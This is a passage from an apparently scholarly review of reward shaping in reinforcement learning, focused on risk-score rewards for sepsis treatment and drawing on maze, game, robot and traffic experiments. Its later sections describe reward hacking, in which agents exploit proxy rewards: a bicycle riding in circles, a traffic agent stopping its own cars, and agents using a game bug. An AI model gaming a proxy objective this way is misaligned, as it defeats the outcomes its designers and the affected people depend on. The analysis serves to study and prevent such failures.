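The discount factor in F can look like a technicality, and it produces some odd rewards. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that when potentials are positive, an improvement smaller than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ earns a negative reward. With γ = 0.9, a patient whose potential rises from 20 to 22 would earn 0.9 × 22 − 20 = −0.2. A designer might well prefer the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which gives 2. But adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) shows what the plain difference contains:

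Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping. The rest is a level reward, because it depends on how high the potential is after the step. An undiscounted change reward therefore contains a small level reward, which the theorem does not cover.

With γ = 0.99, this level reward is a hundredth of the potential Φ at each step. An agent that stayed at the same potential forever would collect a discounted total of (1 − γ)Φ × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals Φ. Over the 18 steps of the sepsis task, it would collect about 17 per cent of Φ, or 85 per cent if γ were 0.9.

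Suppose the potential is minus the SOFA score, and a patient's score falls by 6 at once but rises by 6 again ten steps (forty hours) later. If the extra reward is the plain change in potential, with γ omitted, its discounted total is 6 − 6γ¹⁰, which is 0.57 with γ = 0.99 and 3.9 with γ = 0.9. Potential-based shaping would give this patient the same total as a patient whose score never moved. Omitting γ therefore rewards the temporary improvement, even if the designer didn't intend to. Forty hours with less organ failure may be worth something to a doctor. If so, it belongs in the objective, where someone has to decide how much it is worth compared with survival.

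When γ = 1, the level reward disappears and the plain difference is potential-based. Otherwise, the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged does not apply. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* acknowledges that its own rewards lack this guarantee. A language model wrote them without the discount correction and sometimes with penalties for making no progress.

### Potentials at the end of an episode

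The cancellation also requires the potential to be zero at the end of the episode. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where it is not. From the same state, an agent can reach one ending with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or another with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Leaving out the starting potential, which both choices share, the first ending is worth 100 + 10γ with shaping and the second is worth 1,000γ. The agent therefore chooses the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

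Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward for the last step to zero, but found that this only moves the problem to the states just before the end. The solution is to set the potential itself to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue beyond it. A constant other than zero is safe if all episodes are equally long or γ is 1. Otherwise, the constant's contribution, γⁿ times its value, would depend on the episode's length, n.

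For patients, the correct final reward can look wrong. Suppose the potential is again minus the SOFA score, and a patient has a score of 12 just before the record ends. With a final potential of zero, the last shaping reward is +12 whether the patient lives or dies. This offsets the penalties from earlier steps, so the total depends only on the score at the start. If the designer instead sets the final potential to minus the last SOFA score, the agent is also rewarded for a low score at the end of the record. Patients who die tend to have high scores, so this reward will often agree with the one for survival. Where the two conflict, the agent may accept a lower chance of survival in exchange for a better final score.

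### An original reward that expresses the goal

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, whatever that reward measures. If the terminal reward counts only deaths in hospital, an agent could score well by postponing deaths until after discharge, and shaping would not correct this fault. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* contrasts such shaping with training language models on human preferences, where developers usually have no trusted original reward to preserve.

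If the original reward is always zero, all policies are equally good, and they remain equally good after potential-based shaping. So when a risk score is the only reward, it can favour one treatment over another only if it does not have the potential-based form.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows how potential-based shaping affects learning by comparing two Q-learning agents with the same learning rate. One receives shaping rewards and starts with the estimates Q₀(s, a). The other receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amount at every update.

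In the corridor, suppose square 3 has a potential of 0.5, square 4 has a potential of 0.8, and Q₀ is zero. When the shaped agent steps from square 3 to square 4, the term in brackets in the Q-learning formula is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, all of it from the shaping reward. The term is also 0.22 for the other agent, which starts with estimates of 0.5 for square 3 and 0.8 for square 4. After the update, the two agents' estimates still differ by exactly Φ(s) in every state. Wiewiora's proof extends this argument to every later step by induction.

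To also act alike, the agents must choose actions based only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. The greedy policy and the common exploration rules, such as occasionally taking a random action, meet this condition. The proof assumes a table with a separate estimate for each state-action pair, and a potential that stays fixed.

A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start. The ideal potential would be V*(s), the value of each state under the best policy. In the corridor, every step right would then earn 0, while a step left from square 3 would earn 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The agent could recognise the best action from a single reward, so the task would have a reward horizon of one step in Laud and DeJong's sense. But a designer who knew V* would already have nearly solved the task.

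Using the optimal value function V* as the potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko tested this potential on a 25-by-25 grid with different starting estimates. Agents that started with all estimates at 1 or at −1 did not settle on a good route within 100,000 steps. Those that started at zero learned quickly but took longer to become reliable. This happened because an action's estimate rises at its first update only if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ) times the starting value. If the starting values are too high, the agent has to try every action before it can find the best one, and if they are too low, even a bad action looks like an improvement, so the agent repeats it.

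### Potentials that depend on actions or change over time

A designer may want to give advice about actions as well as states. In 2003, Wiewiora and two co-authors extended potentials to state-action pairs, with the extra reward F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The learned Q-values are then too low by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions. Suppose two doses have true values of 5 and 4 and potentials of 3 and 0. Their learned values are 2 and 4, so a greedy agent picks the worse dose. To preserve the best policy, the agent has to add the potentials back before it compares the doses.

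Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential can also change during training. The shaping reward becomes γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where each state's potential is evaluated at the time the agent is in that state. The terms still cancel if the potentials stay bounded and the final one is zero.

Combining the two extensions led to an error. In 2015, Harutyunyan and co-authors proposed a method that turns any advice into an action-dependent potential, which the agent learns as it goes. They argued that if this potential started at zero, the agent would have nothing to add back. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the agent has to add back the current potential, not the initial one, so the method can lead to a worse policy. The original experiments missed this fault because they used only helpful advice, such as a reward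 for moving right or down towards a goal in the bottom right corner. When Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and adds the advice directly to the agent's choice of action, with a weight that fades to zero.

Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states pose a similar problem, because they are not naturally potential-based. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* compares several corrections by Forbes and co-authors. One subtracts each bonus before the episode ends. A newer one, from 2025, uses the agent's value estimates to adjust the bonus so that an inferior action cannot become the preferred one. In Montezuma's Revenge, this correction kept the benefit of the bonuses, which earlier corrections had not done. In medicine, it would require reliable estimates of how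 each treatment affects survival, which are what the agent is being trained to learn.

### Making shaping work in deep learning

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values, and designers cannot easily choose its starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko instead add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. Adding b/(γ − 1) raises the shaped reward by b at every step except the last. In a task that never ends, this does not change which policy is best, but it had a large effect on learning.

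In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and each step gives a reward of −1. Of the values tested, only b = 0 and b = 1 led to reliable solutions, and b = 1, which cancels the −1, gave the best results. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and receives a reward of 1 per step. It learned faster with b at or below zero than without shaping, but failed almost completely when b was positive.

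A drawback of the constant is that the final potential must stay at zero, so a large constant creates a jump in potential at the end of the episode. On a grid where each step gave a reward of −1, some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time, because ending there had brought a large shaping reward. In theory they would eventually have found the goal, but in these experiments they did not find it in the training time allowed.

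Other recent work tries to avoid designing the potential by hand. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) derives the potential from the agent's own value estimates, so the estimates affect the rewards that train them. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) learns a potential with guidance from a model that processes images and text, and keeps improving it during training. Even if these potentials are inaccurate, the theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, as long as the final potential is zero and each reward uses the right pair of potentials. The theorem does not guarantee that a neural network will train stably, and the 2026 review found that analyses of such feedback loops mostly cover methods that store values in tables.

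Many deep learning agents save past transitions and learn from them repeatedly, which complicates the pairing because the potential may have changed since a transition was saved. If the program updates Φ(s′) but keeps the old Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel. If it updates both, each version of the reward is valid shaping, but the values the network has to learn keep changing. The review found no controlled study of which approach works best.

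### Learning to convergence from fixed records

Wiewiora's result implies that shaping can do much less when an agent learns from hospital records. Starting values matter because they guide exploration and because experience takes time to override them. An agent that learns from fixed records does not explore, and if it keeps updating a table until the estimates for recorded actions stop changing, the starting values of those estimates no longer matter. As long as the agent chooses only among recorded actions, it learns the same policy with potential-based shaping as without it.

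A potential-based risk-score reward has no effect on the final policy, while any other form can change the agent's goal. Adding the reward may still save computation, though the sepsis task needs little of it. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives how the starting Q-function affects the number of training rounds needed, under the strong assumption that each round has the same approximation error.

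Actions missing from the records are an exception. Suppose a recorded dose is worth 0.5 and a dose that no doctor gave keeps its starting value of 0. Without shaping, the agent chooses the recorded dose. If the state has a potential of 0.8, shaping lowers the recorded dose's value to −0.3 and leaves the other at 0, so the agent now chooses a dose it has no evidence for. Offline algorithms that restrict the agent to recorded actions prevent this.

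The case for shaping is stronger with neural networks. A network estimates the values of all states together and rarely fits them exactly, so its errors can lead to different policies with and without shaping. With the usual rewards of +100 and −100, a patient with a 5 per cent risk of dying has a value of 90 and one with a 50 per cent risk has a value of 0. Saving one more patient in every hundred adds only 2. With shaping, the network has to fit Q* − Φ instead of Q*. If the potential tracks the risk of death closely, most of the large differences between patients disappear, which could make the small differences between doses easier to learn. Wiewiora likewise suggested that shaping might help agents with a limited representation of the state. This is plausible, but none of the theorems guarantees it, and a potential that tracked risk poorly would give the network more to fit.

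Among patients who start in the same state, shaping subtracts the same number from every return, so chance makes the returns vary as much as before. Shaping can reduce the variation between patients who start with different degrees of illness, much as a clinical trial can adjust for severity at enrolment. That, too, requires a score that predicts the outcome. A designer could estimate a potential from the records instead, but *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) warns that confounding can bias standard estimates, for example if doctors acted on information missing from the records.

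A good policy also does not prove that the reward helped. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, on many benchmark datasets, offline algorithms learned good and safe policies even when the rewards were zero everywhere or had the wrong sign. The algorithms tended to stay close to the recorded data, which covered a limited and favourable range of behaviour. An agent trained with a risk-score reward may therefore perform well mainly because it learned from the doctors' recorded decisions. To find out whether the reward helped, researchers would have to train the same algorithm on the same records with only the terminal reward, and again with no reward.

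## Experiments in mazes, games and robots

In artificial tasks, researchers can train the same algorithm with and without an extra reward and count how often each agent reaches the goal. Zhai and colleagues tested their theorems this way, and their results strongly support the remark in *Position* that intermediate rewards help. Other researchers have found that sparse rewards work as well or better, and some have seen extra rewards lead an agent away from its goal. Differences between the tasks explain much of this disagreement.

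### Rewards for food, keys and doors

In Zhai and colleagues' version of Pacman, the agent wins by eating every food pellet in a small maze before a ghost catches it. It trains by Q-learning, with a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing. The experiment varies two further rewards, one for each pellet and one for each step the agent survives. These are the win rates over 1,000 trials:

| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 1,500 episodes | 2,500 episodes |
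|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

Without a reward for food, the agent wins almost no games for the first 1,000 episodes, but by episode 1,500 it wins nearly nine in ten. With a reward for food, it starts winning hundreds of episodes earlier, but after 2,500 episodes the two win rates differ by only about two percentage points. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on when the experimenter stops training.

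Part of the benefit here comes from exploration, since an agent that goes after food gets further into the game, wins more often and can learn from those wins. An agent that learns from fixed records would miss that part. This limits how far the early columns apply to hospital records, although they may seem the more relevant ones because researchers who work with such records have a limited number of patients.

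In the last row, the agent also receives a reward of 1 for each step it survives, and its final win rate falls from 98.4 to 12.9 per cent. Before discounting, surviving ten more steps earns as much reward as winning, and winning ends the survival rewards. According to Zhai and colleagues, the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost eventually caught it. A designer could easily have thought this reward harmless, because the agent must survive to win.

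The two rewards differ in the way the theorems predict. The agent can eat each pellet only once, but the survival reward, much like a reward for having a low risk score, can be collected at every step without getting closer to winning.

The maze experiments follow the theorems more closely. On a seven-by-seven grid with a single path, an agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching the exit. In one version, it also earns 1 for each marked square it reaches along the path, once per episode. Zhai and colleagues trained 100 separate agents on each version and tested each agent once. After 36 episodes, all 100 agents with the extra rewards reached the exit, compared with 10 of the 100 without them.

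In a nine-by-nine grid with three routes to the exit, all behind locked doors, the agent receives a reward of 2 for each key it picks up and each door it opens. After 80 episodes, all 100 agents with these rewards reached the exit. Without them, only 10 did, rising to 74 after 160 episodes. Three deep reinforcement learning algorithms that received the grid as an image showed the same pattern, but each was trained only ten times.

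When there are several routes to the goal, intermediate rewards can lead agents to take a longer one, as happened in another grid, called 4-Door. The shortest route takes 12 steps and passes few doors, while a longer one has more keys and doors to collect rewards from. The agents settled on a route of 24 steps when the terminal reward was 10, but averaged 12.2 steps after 3,150 episodes when it was 1,000.

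Discounting explains the difference. With γ = 0.9, a terminal reward B is worth 0.31B at the start of the 12-step route and 0.09B at the start of the 24-step route. A terminal reward of 10 therefore favours the shorter route by about 2.2, which is less than the extra keys and doors are worth on the longer one. A terminal reward of 1,000 favours it by about 225. Even with the larger reward, the agents were slow to change their route. All 100 agents reached the exit by episode 150, but after 750 episodes they still needed 19 steps on average.

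In a maze, a route that is twice as long still ends at the exit. The equivalent in medicine could be a treatment that repeatedly improves the score but leads to a worse outcome. The intermediate reward would then do more harm than in 4-Door, where every route the agent learns reaches the goal.

### Tasks in which sparse rewards did as well or better

In Pacman, eating a pellet is progress whatever the agent does next. Robot tasks often have no such subgoals, so designers base rewards on the distance to a target instead, which can be much less reliable.

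In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, to slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and to pick up a box and hold it in the air. Their sparse reward was −1 at each step until the object was close enough to the target. They also tried shaped rewards based on the object's distance from the target. Level rewards depended only on the distance after the step, and change rewards depended on how much the step had reduced it. The arm did not learn any of the three tasks with any of the shaped rewards, even when the researchers rescaled the distances or added a reward for moving the gripper towards the object.

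The agent also failed on all three tasks with the sparse reward alone, but it solved them almost perfectly when the sparse reward was combined with the method the paper is named after. When the arm pushes a box to the wrong place, this method saves the attempt twice, once with the real target and once with the box's final position as the target. Even a failed attempt then shows the agent how to move a box somewhere. With the shaped rewards, the agent failed even when it used this method.

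Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, minimising the object's total distance from the goal over the episode is a different objective from having the object within a certain radius of the goal at the end. Second, a shaped reward penalises an agent for moving the box the wrong way, which discourages exploration. In some experiments the agent learned not to touch the box at all, which can be the best policy available to an agent that cannot yet push accurately.

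They also describe a task in which a distance reward does work: the agent has to turn one row of zeros and ones into another, changing one digit at a time. With more than 40 digits, an agent that explores at random would practically never reach the target. But every correct change reduces the distance and every wrong change increases it, so the reward shows immediately whether an action was right. In the pushing task, the distance does not change until the arm touches the box, and at first the arm is as likely to push the box away from the target as towards it.

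Relabelling the goal so that a failure counts as a success does not carry over easily to medicine, because a new goal does not make a patient's death a success.

In the robot arm experiments, the rewards affected whether the agent could learn at all. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simpler task, where they could compare both the speed of learning and the quality of the final policy. A simulated arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target and keep it there. They trained 30 agents with each of three reward functions, using the same algorithm and settings:

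- a guiding reward, which is 1 inside the target and otherwise minus the distance to it;
- a contact reward, which is 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere;
- a minimum-time reward, which is −1 at every step until the fingertip comes almost to rest in the target, when the episode ends.

The agents learned fastest with the guiding reward. Those with the minimum-time reward learned more slowly, and their progress varied more from run to run. But after training, the minimum-time agents reached a large target about three times as fast as the others and a small one about twice as fast. They also stayed in the target longer.

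With the small target, the minimum-time agents earned more of the guiding reward than the agents trained on it. The latter had therefore settled on a policy that was poor even by the guiding reward, so the mismatch between that reward and the goal was not the only reason it failed. The learning curves alone would not have shown this, because the guiding reward produced the fastest and smoothest ones.

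The three versions differ in more than their rewards. In the minimum-time version, the episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, and the agent must nearly stop to succeed. In the other two versions, every episode lasts 1,000 steps. Some of the improvement may therefore come from these rules instead of the reward.

To find out when the minimum-time reward works, Vasan and colleagues also counted how often an untrained agent, moving at random, reached the goal in 20,000 steps. Agents learned well in tasks where this happened often and badly where it was rare. The time limit had a large effect on the count, because a long limit gives the agent more time to find the goal but can also leave it stuck in an unhelpful position. From these simulations they concluded that about ten successes in the 20,000 steps should be enough for the agent to learn.

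They then tested this rule on four real robots that learned from camera images. With suitable time limits, the untrained robots averaged between 11 and 19 successes per 20,000 steps. All four learned their tasks within two to three hours, with a reward of −1 per step and no guidance. They also tried a guiding reward on two robot arms, where the minimum-time policies were slightly faster and stayed on target longer than the policies trained with the guiding reward.

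By this standard, the sepsis records contain plenty of successes, since most of the patients survived. But many patients would survive under a range of doses, so each survival gives much less information about whether a particular dose was right than a robot's success gives about which movements reach the target.

*A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) uses four tasks that are harder for a random agent. In three of them, a simulated robot arm has to place a block in a bin, put a lid on a box or insert a peg into a hole. Random movements never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each task. The fourth is a spiral maze, which a random agent failed to solve in 400,000 episodes.

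Their agent receives no reward, only a description of the goal state. It learns a function that estimates how likely a given state and action are to lead to each future state. Training contrasts states that came later in the same episode with states from elsewhere in the data. The agent can therefore learn from every episode, even if it never gets near the goal. It then chooses actions that the function estimates will make the goal state more likely.

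On average, the agents first succeeded after 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 11,724 in the maze and 15,895 with the peg. They learned to move the arm, then to push the object, and later to pick it up, without being rewarded for these stages. By contrast, agents that trained with a standard algorithm and a dense reward, such as one for getting closer to the goal, rarely succeeded. To check that this algorithm was working, Liu and colleagues plotted the reward it received, which rose throughout training even though the agents rarely reached the goal.

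This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the algorithms also differed. Liu and colleagues did not give their algorithm a dense reward, so they cannot tell whether it would have helped. In a fairer comparison, they kept the algorithm the same and changed only the goals the agent pursued while gathering experience. Agents that always attempted the final goal did better than agents that practised on a mixture of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. Liu and colleagues don't fully understand why. The result depended on the network's design, since the method worked badly when they replaced its two separate representations, one for the present state and action and one for the future state, with a single network.

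Both this method and that of Andrychowicz and colleagues learn from what happened after each action, even in failed episodes. This gives them much of the information that a designer would otherwise try to supply through intermediate rewards. Zhai and colleagues compared their subgoal rewards only with ordinary algorithms that had just the terminal reward, so their results don't show how much subgoals would add to a method that already learns from failures.

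### Direct and potential-based shaping on a running robot

Small tasks also provide most of the evidence that potential-based shaping speeds up learning. Klassen's slides describe an experiment by Ng and his co-authors in which an agent has to collect four flags on a grid in order and then go to the goal. Each step costs 1. If t is the estimated number of steps from the start straight to the goal and n is the number of flags collected so far, the potential is

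Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

This is a rough estimate of how many steps remain. If t is 20, each flag raises the potential by 4, about the number of steps the agent no longer has to take. The designer has to know the order of the flags and roughly how far apart they are, so the potential contains a lot of information about the solution.

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested whether the benefit extends to a much more complex task. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed and turning rate. Their baseline reward already gave the agent feedback at every step, with penalties for effort, jerky movements and falling. They added terms for keeping the torso upright, the body at a height of 0.6 metres and the legs aligned. The agent received the value of each term at every step in one version, as in a level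 reward, and the change in each term in the other.

They trained ten agents with each version and ten with the baseline reward alone, and compared the agents by how much baseline reward they earned. All three groups reached similar performance. Potential-based shaping led to slightly faster learning and a slightly higher final return, while direct shaping led to a slightly lower return than no shaping. The groups differed more clearly in consistency, with a variance between runs of 0.95 for potential-based shaping, 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the baseline alone.

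The agents also differed in ways that the return did not capture. Those with only the baseline reward learned to run with their legs turned inwards, and they often fell when turning at high speed. Both kinds of shaping corrected these problems. Agents with direct shaping also kept their bodies at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the height that the designers had picked by hand. With potential-based shaping the average was 0.639 metres, which suggests that the designers' height guided learning without becoming part of the task.

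Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its chosen value. Potential-based shaping gave similar results across most of this range. With direct shaping, large weights made the agent pursue the extra reward at the expense of running. Too much reward for an upright torso, which had looked like a sign of good running, did the most damage because a running body naturally leans and sways.

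This evidence is useful for choosing between a level reward and a change reward, but it has two limitations. Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping term because training was unstable with it, so their reward contained the small level reward described earlier and lost the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Their agent also made 100 decisions per second, so its height or posture could change only slightly between decisions. They point out that the length of a step affects the size of these rewards, which may partly explain why the weights mattered so little. In the sepsis task, a score can change by several points in one four-hour step.

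### How extra rewards lead an agent astray

The best-known example of a misleading reward comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest.

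Klassen reduces this to a simple undiscounted task in which every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, such a step gives 2, while a step back still gives −1. Going forward and back therefore gives 1, and an agent that repeats this often enough will collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping would remove this gain, because each step back would subtract the 3 that the step forward added.

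In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the problem on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. They gave the agent a reward of 1 every time it chose to move right or down, which is sensible advice because the shortest routes consist entirely of such moves. With γ = 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the goal collects a little over 30 from these rewards, plus the reward at the goal. An agent that moves right and left forever collects about 50. In 50 training runs, the agents with this reward got worse as training went on, because they learned to exploit the loop and stopped heading for the goal.

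A similar reward did much less harm in the same paper's pole-balancing task, where Harutyunyan and colleagues rewarded the agent for moving the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. An agent that keeps collecting this reward also keeps the pole up, which is what the designer wants. However, a perfectly upright pole needs no correction and earns no bonus, so an agent can do better by letting it lean a little and then correcting it.

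These cases show that repeated rewards are more dangerous when the agent has to reach a goal and stop than when it has to keep something going. Intensive care has features of both tasks, because the patient has to stay alive but the treatment should also end. A reward for correcting a bad state has the same flaw as the one for the leaning pole, because the agent cannot earn it when a patient never deteriorates.

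Randløv and Alstrøm could see that something was wrong because the bicycle went round in circles. Designers often adjust the reward until the agent behaves as they want. Vasan and colleagues cite 2023 work by Booth and co-authors showing that this trial and error can lead to overfitting, where the reward suits the particular algorithm used during the adjustment. Such overfitting would make it hard to compare algorithms fairly. It also fits the finding in *Position* that changing the reward changed which algorithm performed best on the sepsis records.

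The problem extends beyond small simulated tasks. Vasan and colleagues warn that improvised shaping can change which policy is best, and they also cite a 2023 paper by Knox and co-authors on rewards for autonomous driving to support this. In driving, as in medicine, designers have to combine several aims, such as progress and safety, in one number, and balancing them badly can be dangerous. But driving researchers can test a policy in a simulator, which researchers with only hospital records cannot do.

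### Reward hacking

A circling bicycle is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its proxy reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the true objective. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse and co-authors gave a formal definition. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and let J̃(π) be its expected return under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if the set of policies under consideration contains two policies, π and π′, such that

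J̃(π′) > J̃(π) but J(π′) < J(π).

A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can improve the proxy score while making the true outcome worse. If no pair of policies does this, the proxy is unhackable. This depends on which policies are available, so a proxy may be safe for an agent with few options but unsafe for one with many.

Skalse and co-authors proved that this condition is very strict when the set contains every possible policy, including those that choose actions at random. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected return. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. An agent whose policy has some chance of taking each action in every state can change these frequencies slightly in any direction that the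 environment allows. Unless one return is constant or both increase in exactly the same directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

Adding potential-based shaping to the true reward passes this test because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Almost any other risk-score reward fails it. But the result does not show how much harm a proxy will do or whether an agent will find the policies that exploit it, so both need to be tested in experiments.

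Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran such experiments in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, the Atari game Riverraid and blood glucose control. They defined a true reward for each environment, trained agents on nine proxy rewards and measured how the true reward changed as the agents became more capable. They made the agents more capable mostly by enlarging their neural networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

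They divided the proxies into three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right aims but gives them the wrong relative importance. An ontological error replaces an aim with a different measure of the same idea, and an error of scope measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell:

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? |
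|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | misweighting | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for changing lanes | misweighting | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | average speed instead of commuting time | ontological | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | scope | yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 | too small a penalty for harm to health | misweighting | no |
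| COVID-19 | political cost left out | ontological | yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | misweighting | no |
| Riverraid | penalty for shooting | ontological | no |
| Blood glucose | health risk instead of cost | ontological | yes, gradually |

Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, while a different measure or too narrow a scope did harm in four of five. There are too few cases for a general rule, but the distinction is useful for clinical rewards. Combining survival with a risk score requires choosing weights, while using the score alone replaces survival with a different measure. Judging a patient only until 48 hours after sepsis onset also limits the reward's scope in time.

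The traffic example shows how a reasonable measure can fail. Higher average speed usually means shorter commutes, but an agent can also raise the average by stopping some cars. In this example, the agent controls some of the cars trying to join a busy main road. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop their own cars before the merge. Suppose 20 cars are on the main road and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all 21 then travel at 18 metres per second, the average speed is 18. If it stays stopped and the other 20 continue at 20 metres per second, the average is about 19, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

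In the COVID-19 simulation, the agent sets the level of social distancing. When its reward left out political cost, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the policy was good for public health and the economy. It scored badly on the true reward, which includes political cost, because it imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection. Whether a policy counts as reward hacking therefore depends on how the true reward is defined, and in this case on whether it should include political cost.

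One of the Riverraid proxies had the opposite effect. Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the game gives points for destroying enemies. More capable agents shot less but survived much longer and gained points by passing checkpoints, so optimizing the proxy raised the true reward even though the two seemed to conflict. Some agents also found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, which let them survive without playing.

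A reward for survival thus helped in Riverraid but greatly hurt performance in Zhai and colleagues' Pacman. In Riverraid, an agent that survives normally also moves forward and passes more checkpoints. In Pacman, an agent can survive for a while without eating anything. The same reward can be a good or a bad measure of progress, depending on what else the agent can do while collecting it.

Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in ways other than enlarging their networks. In Riverraid, they trained agents for longer on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement. The true reward rose at first and later fell, although larger networks had not caused a fall with this proxy. In the traffic task, letting the agent control its acceleration more precisely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID-19 task, more testing gave the agent better information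 about infections, and the true reward fell slightly.

A better algorithm or a larger network therefore does not fix a poor clinical reward, and may make its effects worse. Gradual testing may not give enough warning. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, as the agent changed to a different kind of behaviour. Results from smaller networks would not have predicted this. Pan and colleagues suggest detecting unusual behaviour by checking new policies against a trusted policy of moderate quality. In medicine, the doctors' recorded decisions could serve as that comparison, but an unusual treatment policy might also be an improvement, and the comparison alone would not show whether it was.

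In most of these environments, the proxy and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated, yet reward hacking still happened. This is the finding most relevant to risk scores. A correlation describes how two measures vary together across observed behaviour, but training pushes an agent towards whatever behaviour maximises the proxy, observed or not. For example, average speed and short commutes usually go together, but an agent can raise the average speed by not letting its own cars join the road. Similarly, a strong association between a risk score and death among patients treated by doctors does not establish that a policy that lowers the score will save lives.

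## What published clinical rewards pay for

The formula for a risk-score reward gives some indication of how an agent would go about earning it, because anyone can apply the formula to an imaginary patient and see which course of illness has the highest return. It also helps to set such a reward beside the conditions of the proofs that intermediate rewards speed up learning:

| Condition in the proofs | Risk-score reward in hospital records |
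|---|---|
| The agent can collect each intermediate reward only once | A patient can improve, relapse and improve again, so the same improvement can earn a reward repeatedly |
| An action in a given state always has the same result | Patients in the same recorded state respond differently to the same dose |
| Intermediate rewards are positive and equal | Rewards vary in size and are often negative |
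| The agent can reach the goal from every state | Some patients die whatever dose they receive |
| The agent knows how the environment works or can learn by trial | The agent has only a fixed set of recorded decisions |

None of the conditions holds. Intermediate rewards could still help, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, Zhai and colleagues' Pacman agent learned faster with rewards for food even though the game has a penalty for losing. The most important condition is that the agent can collect each reward only once, which prevents it from looping to collect the same reward repeatedly.

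Some clinical events come closer to one-way states. If an episode ends when a patient leaves intensive care, the patient can leave only once per episode. Patients can return, however, and Raghu et al. and Kondrup et al. both include readmission as a patient variable. A designer could also reward only the first time a patient comes off vasopressors, and record in the state that this has happened, as with the key in the corridor. But the sepsis agent controls the vasopressor dose, so it could earn the bonus by stopping the drug too early.

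Discharge is harder to bring about in this way, but it comes so late that rewarding it hardly shortens the wait for feedback.

### Rewards for keeping a patient stable

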